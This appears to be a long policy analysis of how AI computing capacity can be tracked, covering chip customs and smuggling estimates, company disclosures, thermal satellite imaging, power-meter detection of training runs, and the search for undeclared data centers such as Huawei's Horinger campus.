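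Customs records can help show which countries AI chips go to. Epoch's database of chip imports, released in October 2026, indicates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found a similar American share by counting known clusters instead of shipments, so the agreement is reassuring.

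Customs records use broad product categories. According to World Trade Atlas, an unsigned website on trade data, the usual codes group AI chips with ordinary processors and personal computers. Analysts have to infer the AI share from prices, trading partners and sudden changes. Federal Reserve staff (2026) have used trade data to follow AI-related imports. However, they treat their separate data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, and they leave China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lack information.

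A sudden jump in shipments can be hard to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Malaysia might have been building data centers, or traders might have been passing chips on to China. Buyers may also have been stocking up before a new US export rule took effect. Fortune (2025) reports that the US government had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to make sure servers reached their intended destinations.

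Comparing the importing and exporting countries' records of the same trade is more informative. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Mismatches also occur in legitimate trade, for example when goods pass through a third country, but this one is unusually large and involves the product smugglers would be moving.

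### Exports to China

Nvidia's legal sales to China are easier to estimate than most, because export controls led it to design separate models for that market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a less certain estimate of about 198,000 for China's purchases of the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. Legal sales may grow again. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia was restarting production of the H200 for Chinese customers.

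Estimates of China's own production differ much more. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000. Epoch suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei had been using processors from TSMC and imported memory. Epoch's own estimate is 800,000 chips, equivalent to about 530,000 H100s. A government that relied on the Commerce Department's figure without knowing what it covered could underestimate Huawei's output by a factor of four.

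Chips from Huawei's competitor Cambricon are much easier to count because the company publishes unit sales. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025. Epoch subtracts about 7,000 small chips for other uses, leaving 110,000 data-center chips worth roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch could also check its 2024 figure against sales to Cambricon's largest customer, which many observers take to be ByteDance. That customer accounted for 79% of revenue that year, and independent reports put ByteDance's purchases at about 80% of the chips.

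No one has direct totals for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with chips that left legitimate channels, according to indictments and journalists. The second multiplies the number of sellers inside China by how much each sells.

The alleged diversions add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of this:

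- **Supermicro:** American prosecutors accuse employees of this server maker of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company. Epoch values the servers at 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly puts only $510 million of them in China.
- **Megaspeed:** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch values the missing 50,000 at 111,000 H100-equivalents. No one has shown that they reached China.

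Epoch then lowers the alleged total to account for cases that may be false or exaggerated, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that authorities and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%. The result depends more on this guess than on any other. Halving the alleged total and dividing by 25% would give about 560,000, close to the 530,000 that Epoch's model produces. A detection rate of 80% would give about 176,000.

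The estimate based on sellers comes out higher, at about 700,000. It relies on reports such as The Wall Street Journal's count of more than 70 distributors in 2024. Epoch combines the two estimates into one, which it compares with earlier work:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
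| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they share a source. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the Center for a New American Security's figure (CNAS 2025), and Epoch took part of its model of sellers from the same work. Only Epoch's list of diversions adds much independent evidence, and it depends on two unproven cases. Still, the estimates make it very unlikely that smuggling was negligible. If Epoch's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

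Nvidia's public position conflicts with this evidence. When the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had moved $1 billion of its chips to China in three months, Nvidia replied that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer. The newspaper found no sign that Nvidia was involved in the smuggling or knew about it. By Epoch's conversion, $1 billion bought about 44,000 H100-equivalents, slightly below the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. The Supermicro indictment and the missing Megaspeed chips have since made Nvidia's statement harder to believe, though no court has ruled on most of the allegations.

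The trade gap with Malaysia supports the higher estimates. If the missing $3.2 billion of servers contained the same mix of chips as the Supermicro shipments, this one route would account for about 180,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, argues that its findings understate the volume because it examined only six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

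Sellers' inspections have caught some problems but can fail. One broker arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, but Epoch lists the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers diverted. An inspection only shows where the servers were on that day, so a government that depends on such checks would want to repeat them.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centers outside China. This was generally legal in early 2026, and neither the smuggling estimates nor the customs data include it.

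### What companies tell investors

AI companies need so much money that they have to tell investors a good deal about what they are building. CoreWeave's disclosures are among the most detailed. The prospectus (Form S-1) it filed with the US securities regulator in March 2025, as it prepared to go public, gave its number of GPUs and its power capacity for three years. Later earnings reports updated the power figure.

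| What CoreWeave disclosed | Date it applies to | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 GPUs and 10 MW | End of 2022 | March 2025 |
| 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW | End of 2023 | March 2025 |
| 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW | End of 2024 | March 2025 |
| 850 MW | End of 2025 | By April 2026 |
| About 1.7 GW | Planned for the end of 2026 | By April 2026 |

Epoch used CoreWeave's growth in GPUs and power to work out which chips it had added. In 2024, CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per GPU. An H100 server needs about 1,454 watts per GPU, including other computing equipment, so nearly all the new chips must have been H100s or the similar H200s.

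CoreWeave stopped giving GPU counts after 2024, so Epoch assumes that it bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. This gives 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000. The range looks too narrow, because it doesn't allow for CoreWeave having bought a different mix. But at typical rental prices and 80% occupancy, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

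Another of Epoch's checks doesn't work. Epoch applied Abilene's ratio of computing to power and got 734,000 H100-equivalents, which seems to agree only because it used 590 MW as the IT power of the part of Abilene then thought to be running. That figure matches the facility power of four buildings, whose IT power would be about 412 MW. With 412 MW, the same check gives more than a million H100-equivalents, because Abilene's chips are newer than much of CoreWeave's fleet.

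CoreWeave's plan to reach 1.7 GW was public at least eight months before the end of 2026. If the company used Blackwells for the additional 850 MW, it would gain about a million H100-equivalents. A government could have learned from this alone that CoreWeave was about to double its power capacity, but not where the new chips would go or who would rent them, because these figures are for the whole company.

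News about a single deal can be more specific. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for Abilene. The report came well in advance, since Oracle still hadn't finished installing the chips in April 2026. The chip count agrees with Crusoe's figure of 50,000 GPUs per building.

The $40 billion price seems too high for 400,000 GPUs, though. GB200 racks cost less than $50,000 per GPU, so that many should cost about $20 billion. Epoch suggests that the larger sum may include an expansion or equipment other than computers. Dividing $40 billion by $50,000 would have given 800,000 GPUs, twice the reported number. Estimating the number of chips from a deal's price can therefore be misleading unless analysts know what the price covers.

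Capital spending, the money a company puts into buildings and equipment, has the same weakness. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025 and Meta $72 billion, but neither company says how much of that went to AI chips. Amazon's total includes retail warehouses. Epoch mainly uses these totals to test other estimates. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue from 11% to 13% because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.

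Oracle rents its data centers and their owners paid to build them, so the "vast majority" of Oracle's $35 billion in capital spending over the year to November 2025 went on computing equipment. Its spending is therefore a better guide to its chips than Google's spending is to Google's, but a poorer guide to how much space it will have. Leases can also reveal a provider's plans before the chips arrive. SemiAnalysis found that Oracle leased more than 2 GW of data-center capacity in the United States between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company, and OpenAI began training at Abilene only in mid-2025.

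The separate companies that developers set up for single projects can also make it unclear who owns the chips. xAI owns Colossus 2 jointly with outside investors, and Meta will share ownership of its planned Hyperion data center. Epoch assigns such sites to the AI company for simplicity. A reporting law would have to be more precise, because the chips' legal owner could be a company with no staff and no knowledge of what the tenant runs on them. Lenders will usually ask about the tenant, the power supply and the opening date, because the rent repays the loan. If the loan is private, the public may never see that information, but a government could require the borrower to provide it.

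Investor disclosures and chip sales figures tend to arrive late. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may take weeks or months to reach a working data center. But Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025, CoreWeave was installing chips only about five weeks after Nvidia recorded the sale. Companies publish their results some weeks after each quarter ends, so some of a quarter's chips may already be training a model by the time an analyst can count them.

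### Hiring

Some researchers have proposed monitoring employment to find hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which include tracking where AI researchers work. They don't test whether this would reveal a site or a training run, but they note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces.

A job advertisement for technicians or electricians usually names a town, which might lead an analyst to a site close to opening. An advertisement for researchers who train large models shows what a company is working on, but it is weak evidence of where or when a particular run will happen, because the researchers can work far from the computers and may spend years on many runs. Without a record of how often such advertisements have preceded a new site or run, a government would do best to treat them as a reason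 to check permits and satellite images.

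## What heat and power measurements show about use

Heat leaving a building and electricity entering it are more direct evidence of use than cooling units, permits and chip sales, which show what a site could do but not whether its computers are on or what they are computing. Thermal cameras can often show from a distance that a site is running. To tell training from inference, an observer needs fast readings of the power supply, and so far researchers have tested this only in simulations and on small numbers of chips.

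### Is the site running?

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which warm surfaces give off more strongly than cold ones. The number and size of the cooling units indicate a data center's capacity, while their temperature can show whether it is in use. Transformers also warm up under load. A drone or light aircraft can carry a thermal camera close enough to distinguish individual machines, but it has to fly near the site and follow local rules. Satellites can cover countries that would never allow such a flight, but their images are much coarser.

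Thermal images from NASA's Landsat satellites are free, but each pixel is 100 metres across, so a whole row of cooling units blurs into one. The British company SatVu offers much sharper images. SatVu (2026) announced the launch of its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in late June. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) gives the resolution as 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a building 300 metres long and 100 metres wide covers about 2,400 pixels, compared with three in a Landsat image. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu describes its cameras as 30 times more powerful than Landsat's, which is about the ratio of the two pixel widths.

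SatVu claims that its images can show a data center starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it, and can show when only part of a supposedly operational campus is drawing power. The second ability would have been useful at Abilene in April 2026, when Epoch AI counted four buildings in service and Oracle's figures implied about two.

SatVu gives no accuracy test for these claims. Its one close-up of a data center shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and was published before HotSat-2 was in orbit. The satellite's first images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show two oil refineries and a gas plant. HotSat-2 photographed one of the refineries, in Cuba, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This is encouraging, but a refinery is probably an easier target because its furnaces and flares are far hotter than a data center's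 cooling units.

SatVu also advertises continuous monitoring "regardless of weather", which is doubtful because clouds block thermal infrared and a single satellite in low orbit can photograph a site only when it passes overhead. *Satellite*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's database, lists HotSat-2's northbound equator crossing at noon local time, so its daytime images of any one place will come from about the same hour. SatVu plans a fleet of eight satellites, which would allow more frequent images but not continuous monitoring.

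The images of hot turbines at Colossus and cold cooling units at Vineland suggest that thermal cameras can settle factual disputes. But neither source is neutral, since opponents of Colossus supplied the first set and SynMax, which supplied the second, sells its analysis. Each set also covers only one site. A better test would compare thermal images of many data centers with records of the power they were using at the time.

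Thermal images are better at showing whether equipment is on than how hard it is working. A cooling unit's temperature depends on the weather and its fan speed as well as on the computers it cools. Cooling towers release much of their heat by evaporating water, which warms their surfaces very little. Two buildings using the same power can therefore look quite different.

Thermal images are almost useless for distinguishing training from inference. The two need comparable amounts of power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data centers affect the grid. They differ most clearly in how their power use changes from one second to the next, but the metal and water between the chips and the outside air even out changes that fast, so the images don't show them.

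### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs each process a small part of the data. They calculate how the model's internal numbers should change, then exchange results so that they can all make the same change. They use more power while calculating than while exchanging results. No GPU can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so power use rises and falls across the whole cluster at once.

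*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the rate of this cycle at 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Its simulation is based on published measurements in which calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle and power then falls by about 30%. If Abilene used all 824 MW of its IT power for one such run, and nothing smoothed the demand, its power use would drop by almost 250 MW about once a second. Larger drops are possible. For example, Mughees and colleagues report that saving a copy of the model can take a cluster from nearly full power towards 20% to 25% within seconds.

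Inference lacks this steady cycle because users' requests arrive at unpredictable times and need different amounts of work. The software that runs the model adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the length of a step keeps changing. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, inference causes larger fluctuations than training at frequencies around one cycle a second, but spreads them over many frequencies instead of concentrating them at one.

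*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of power use in cloud data centers. The study found that training clusters had only about 3% of their power capacity to spare, because their servers' power use peaked at the same time. Inference clusters had about 21% to spare.

The cycle of rising and falling power during training is strongest in large runs. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single Nvidia A100, the cycle changed the chip's power by only a few watts out of about 370, because a single chip doesn't have to wait for others. Power meters should therefore work best on the large runs that governments most want to know about.

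### Detecting the rhythm with a power meter

Kimpson and colleagues had no power records from a large data center, so they generated artificial ones. In their simulated data center, one main job accounts for 90% of the computers' peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is either training or inference, and the detector has to identify which from five minutes of readings of the site's total power.

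A search for one fixed frequency often misses a real run, because the run's speed changes as chips overheat or network links become congested. In the simulations, a standard test of this kind detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the frequency typically varied by 0.1 cycles a second and 23% when it varied by 0.4.

The study instead uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a changing frequency. It has three steps:

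1. Divide the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the power fluctuations at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Strength here means the logarithm of the signal at that frequency divided by the frame's median.
3. Choose one frequency per frame so as to get the highest possible score:

score = (sum of the chosen strengths − number of frequency steps moved between frames) ÷ number of frames

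Training scores highly because the same slowly drifting rhythm lasts for the whole five minutes. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they change from frame to frame, and following those changes lowers the score. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm level at about 0.91, which 1% of simulated traces without a large training run would exceed. Their example inference trace scored 0.73.

At this alarm level, the method detected every undisguised training run when the frequency wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% at 1.5 cycles a second, the largest drift tested. Each result comes from 200 simulated traces. The theoretical best for any detector was at most four percentage points higher.

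The meter can be fairly simple. It has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection about as much, because the high and low parts of the cycle largely cancelled out. Two readings a second are enough if the meter has no anti-alias filter, which would remove fluctuations too fast for its sampling rate. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the same range of frequencies.

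At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute period, a data center that was only running inference would set off about three false alarms a day, since each day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this number by combining the results from successive periods. Their combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Frontier runs last weeks or months, so a government could wait for this stronger evidence before acting.

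### Measuring individual chips

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements much closer to the chips by clamping a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training and running 17 open models, doing other computing, or sitting idle. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of the data used to develop it.

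The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip adjusts the model's weights at the end of a step. Memory speed limits this stage, so the chip briefly draws noticeably less power. Training can therefore be recognised from a chip's power draw, but the study did not test whether a meter for the whole building could detect it.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training without a probe. Once a second, it reads nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. One reading a second is too slow for Kimpson and colleagues' detector, but this software can use the level of several signals and how they change together. Training also needs about three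 times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

The software's false-positive rate was 3.06%. At a site with 100,000 chips running only inference, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any time if the errors were independent. A frontier run should still be recognisable, because the software would flag most of the run's chips at once.

The main difficulty is that the owner's software reads these measurements and could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. A government-owned probe would avoid that problem, but inspectors would need access to the machines.

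In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it did permitted work, which was either inference or nothing. Software then flagged anything that looked different, without having been taught to recognise training. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 training episodes in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

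This approach depends on complete recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all of the idle time. A different setup mistake caused the monitor to miss all 188 episodes without any sign of a fault. Testing the monitor on a sample of known training exposed the mistake.

| Study | What it measured | Readings per second | Result |
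|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data center | At least 2 | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cable | 10 million | 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and other work apart |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine types of chip | 1 | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from everything else |
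| Kimpson | Current in one chip's power cable | About 200,000 | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged |

The studies tested their software on different tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Disguising training can lower detection rates, but it usually makes the training slower or less efficient.

### From simulations to a real data center

The main weakness of the whole-building method is that no one has tested it on the measured power of a large AI data center. The training half of the simulation is based on published figures, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves and have not compared it with real measurements. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the false-alarm rate will be higher.

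Suitable data is scarce. Vercellino and colleagues mention a published power profile of a whole facility during training, but it covers only a few minutes and gives relative values instead of megawatts. They have released their own measurements of training, fine-tuning and inference on Nvidia H100s. These were taken ten times a second, which is fast enough to show the rhythm of power use, so researchers could use them for a partial test. But the largest training job used only 16 servers with four GPUs each, and the team modeled the power use of a whole data center instead of measuring it.

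Other activities can look like training. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of a company processing documents or test questions in bulk, which may repeat the same operations at regular intervals. Some chips also produce regular power fluctuations of their own. On the A100, the power-control system caused fluctuations at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the workload varied, which overlaps with the range the detector searches. These fluctuations should matter less at a large site because, unlike the chips in a training run, thousands of separate controllers would not be synchronized.

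Training may also have rhythms that the detector isn't set up to find. Mughees and colleagues describe communication between chips every 25 to 50 milliseconds. These could be shorter exchanges within a training step, but a meter designed for the slower cycle would not measure them properly. Reinforcement learning could also be harder to recognise, since the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do in inference.

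Batteries could remove the signal altogether. Large swings in demand are hard on the grid, so data centers have good reason to install batteries that charge when the chips use less power and discharge when they use more. A meter at the site's entrance would then record nearly constant demand. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the computer racks, the meter would have to be there too.

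A correct alarm would show that a large job with a training-like rhythm was under way, but not which model it would produce. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone set only a loose limit on the amount of computation.

### Could outsiders use grid data instead?

All these methods need equipment at the site or readings from the chips, so they are not open-source tracking. A government would need the owner's consent or a legal power to use them. An outsider would need measurements from the public grid that were frequent enough to show the rhythm of power use and local enough to tie it to one data center.

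The detector needs at least 7,200 power readings an hour from a single site, and familiar public figures are less frequent and cover wider areas. The US Energy Information Administration, for example, publishes electricity demand as hourly totals for large areas.

Utilities have faster instruments called synchrophasors, which measure voltage and current at points on the grid many times a second. Mughees and colleagues report that synchrophasors in Northern Virginia helped reveal an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second, which the utility Dominion Energy traced to a single data center campus. Recording an oscillation that fast directly takes about 30 readings a second, far more than the training rhythm requires.

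The oscillation was much faster than the training rhythm and may have been unrelated to training. Still, the case shows that a utility can link a pattern on the grid to one campus. It is unclear whether any public source offers data this good. Grid measurements would also miss much of the activity at a site that generates its own electricity, as Colossus 2 appears to have done in late 2025.

Major grid disturbances sometimes show the public roughly how much data center equipment is running. When a power line in Northern Virginia failed in July 2024, data centers switched to backup systems and demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 MW, so they had been using at least that much just before. But the drop was spread across 25 to 30 substations, so it revealed little about any one site.

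Hourly records for a single data center could be more useful, even though they are far too infrequent to show the rhythm. Mughees and colleagues describe training as a steady load, close to full power for days or months, while inference follows users' daily and weekly habits. A constant load would therefore suggest training, and a daily rise and fall would suggest inference. This is weaker evidence than the rhythm, because a company can also keep its load steady by serving customers in many time zones or filling quiet hours with other work. The records are also hard for outsiders to get. Vercellino and colleagues note that large cloud companies rarely disclose their sites' electricity use because they consider it sensitive business information.

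## Finding sites that nobody has announced

Analysts can learn a lot about a data center from its cooling units, heat and power draw, but only once they know where it is. Although Colossus 2 was hard to measure from official records, nobody had to search for it, because xAI and the local utility were both discussing it in public. A company or government that wanted to keep a training run secret would not announce the site, so outsiders would have to pick it out from all the other large buildings in a country.

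An estimate of a known site's power is still useful if it is off by a factor of 1.4, but an analyst who misses a site has no estimate for it and usually doesn't know that anything is missing. There is also much less research on finding sites than on measuring them.

### How much of the world's AI computing researchers have located

Epoch AI estimates that its database of AI data centers covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. The 90% interval is wide, from 30% to 79%, presumably because both the capacity of the listed sites and the world total are estimates. At the end of November, the database had 99 sites totaling 15.7 GW of IT power.

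Koopmanschap and Barten give a much lower figure of 15%, but they cite Epoch's work from 2025, and the number probably dates from the database's launch that November. Coverage has grown quickly since then. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) put it at 26% at the end of March, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in September. The March figure may be slightly too high, since 20.2 million was the world total three months earlier. Some of the growth came from new buildings at known campuses rather than from sites Epoch discovered.

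These percentages don't measure how likely Epoch would be to find a secret site. Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and concentrates on the largest, so much of the missing half is probably in older buildings and smaller clusters that it hasn't tried to list. Most owners of the sites it has listed made no effort to hide them, so even complete coverage of such sites would be weak evidence that Epoch could find one that its owner had tried to hide.

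### How Epoch finds a site

Epoch's searches usually start from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post, or an entry in another database. The New York Times first alerted it to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some of them were in Madison County, Epoch looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. It found large buildings there and recognised them as Amazon's by comparing them with a data center in Indiana. This worked well, but Epoch already knew which county to search and whose buildings to look for.

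Epoch found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site by accident while looking for one of the sites of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio. This is closer to finding a site without any leads, although Epoch was searching where it already expected a data center.

Epoch acknowledges that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or databases. Its researchers have more trouble locating sites below 100 MW, but a site close to that size could still host a frontier training run.

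Software could search satellite images for new sites without a written clue. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab led work on a global dataset of satellite images with heavy construction marked, which researchers can use to develop and test programs that scan large areas for such construction. A program like this would flag a new warehouse as readily as a new data center, so it would need a second step to tell them apart.

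### Clymer's image classifier

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) attempts that second step. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. If the classifier found 20 out of 20, it could still miss up to about 14% of all such sites, at 95% confidence. If it found 100 out of 100, the limit would be 3%.

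The result for small sites is also weaker than it looks, because missing all four is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 53%. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could begin to fail anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, though a search would depend heavily on this. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings and 50 data centers above 10 MW. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Analysts could check that many by hand, but they would struggle with the 10,000 that a 10% rate would produce.

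### What gives a site away at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten consider how data centers become harder to detect as they get smaller. Their power figures assume roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The last column of the table is calculated with the training-time formula, assuming 35% utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
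| 100,000 | 100 MW | Rows of cooling towers or chillers | 17 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a small building | 5.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4.6 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning condensers | 46 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling is unusually large for its building. The computers fit in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

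A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Its chillers look like those serving about a fifth of American commercial floor space. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of commercial buildings. Aircraft can photograph these sites in finer detail than satellites can, but the photographs still show only the outside, and a government hiding a site can close its airspace.

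Electricity records also make large sites easier to find than small ones. A constant load of 10 MW stands out to a utility, and Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had only 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size, though they thought this was probably an undercount. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration had identified also run day and night. At 1 MW, there could be as many as 30,000 data centers alone. At 0.1 MW, a site would be one of millions of similar customers in the United States. The method also needs the utility's help, and it fails if the site generates its own power.

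Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. If someone does, they think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. (The chips that analysts cannot trace to an owner set a much higher limit, of around a million.)

This rests on very little research. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and that the effects of deliberate concealment are highly uncertain. As far as their review shows, no one has published a trial in which one team hid a data center and another looked for it.

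The 10,000 figure may be too optimistic even without concealment. Clymer tested whether software could recognise a data center, which is easier than finding one, and Epoch has trouble finding sites ten times as large. Buildings without visible fans, like Amazon's, would be harder to recognise. Newer chips also put more computing into the same 10 MW, about 12,400 H100-equivalents with GB200s and 22,000 with Nvidia's Rubin chips. At 22,000, a run of 1e26 operations would take about 11 weeks instead of five and a half months.

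A detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents would still be low enough to find the site of a typical frontier run. A run the size of Grok 4's would take more than two years on that much hardware, so a developer in a hurry would need a much larger and more visible building. But an agreement that banned much smaller runs would need a lower detection limit. Four of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten review set specific caps on training compute, and the strictest would ban training above 1e24 operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could pass that cap in 17 days.

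A developer could also divide a run among several small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites with H100s would have the same capacity as the 100,000-chip cluster, though slower links between them would reduce utilization. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on detecting secret data centers. This is sensible for chips not yet made, but it helps less with those already sold, which someone would still have to locate through declarations, inspections or a search.

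### Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how much open sources can establish about a Chinese data center that its owner has announced. Builders began clearing land after an official ceremony on 8 October 2023, and Epoch AI has since followed the project through images of three separate zones. Two have the heavy cooling that AI computers need, but the northern zone doesn't, so Epoch leaves it out of its estimate.

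Epoch saw several clues in the images about which buildings were running: the coloured streaks left by spinning fans, water vapour above Building 1 and cars parked in front of Building 4.

| Date | Latest building to open | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
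| 22 December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| 17 February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Local officials also publish useful information. They announced in September 2026 that Building 2 had finished its "completion acceptance filing", and Epoch added three months to allow for installing the servers.

The power estimate seems fairly secure. Epoch estimates 286 MW for Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5, apparently as facility power. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch's analysis, Epoch compared its estimate with the capacities of the backup generators (230 MW) and the substation (304 MW), which fall on either side of it.

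The number of chips is much less certain. Epoch estimates about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, but it inferred the chip models from Huawei's sales. It also assumes about 76% of the rack space is in use, a rate reported for the wider Horinger New Area and not for these buildings. If every rack were full, the buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

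In an analysis published on 6 November, Epoch estimated Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. By the end of the month, Epoch had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers the share to about 5.5%. Horinger has about 14% as much IT power as Colossus 2, so much of the gap comes from Huawei's less efficient chips. Horinger is still large enough for a frontier-scale run. With all its chips on one job at 35% utilization, it would perform 1e26 operations in about three weeks.

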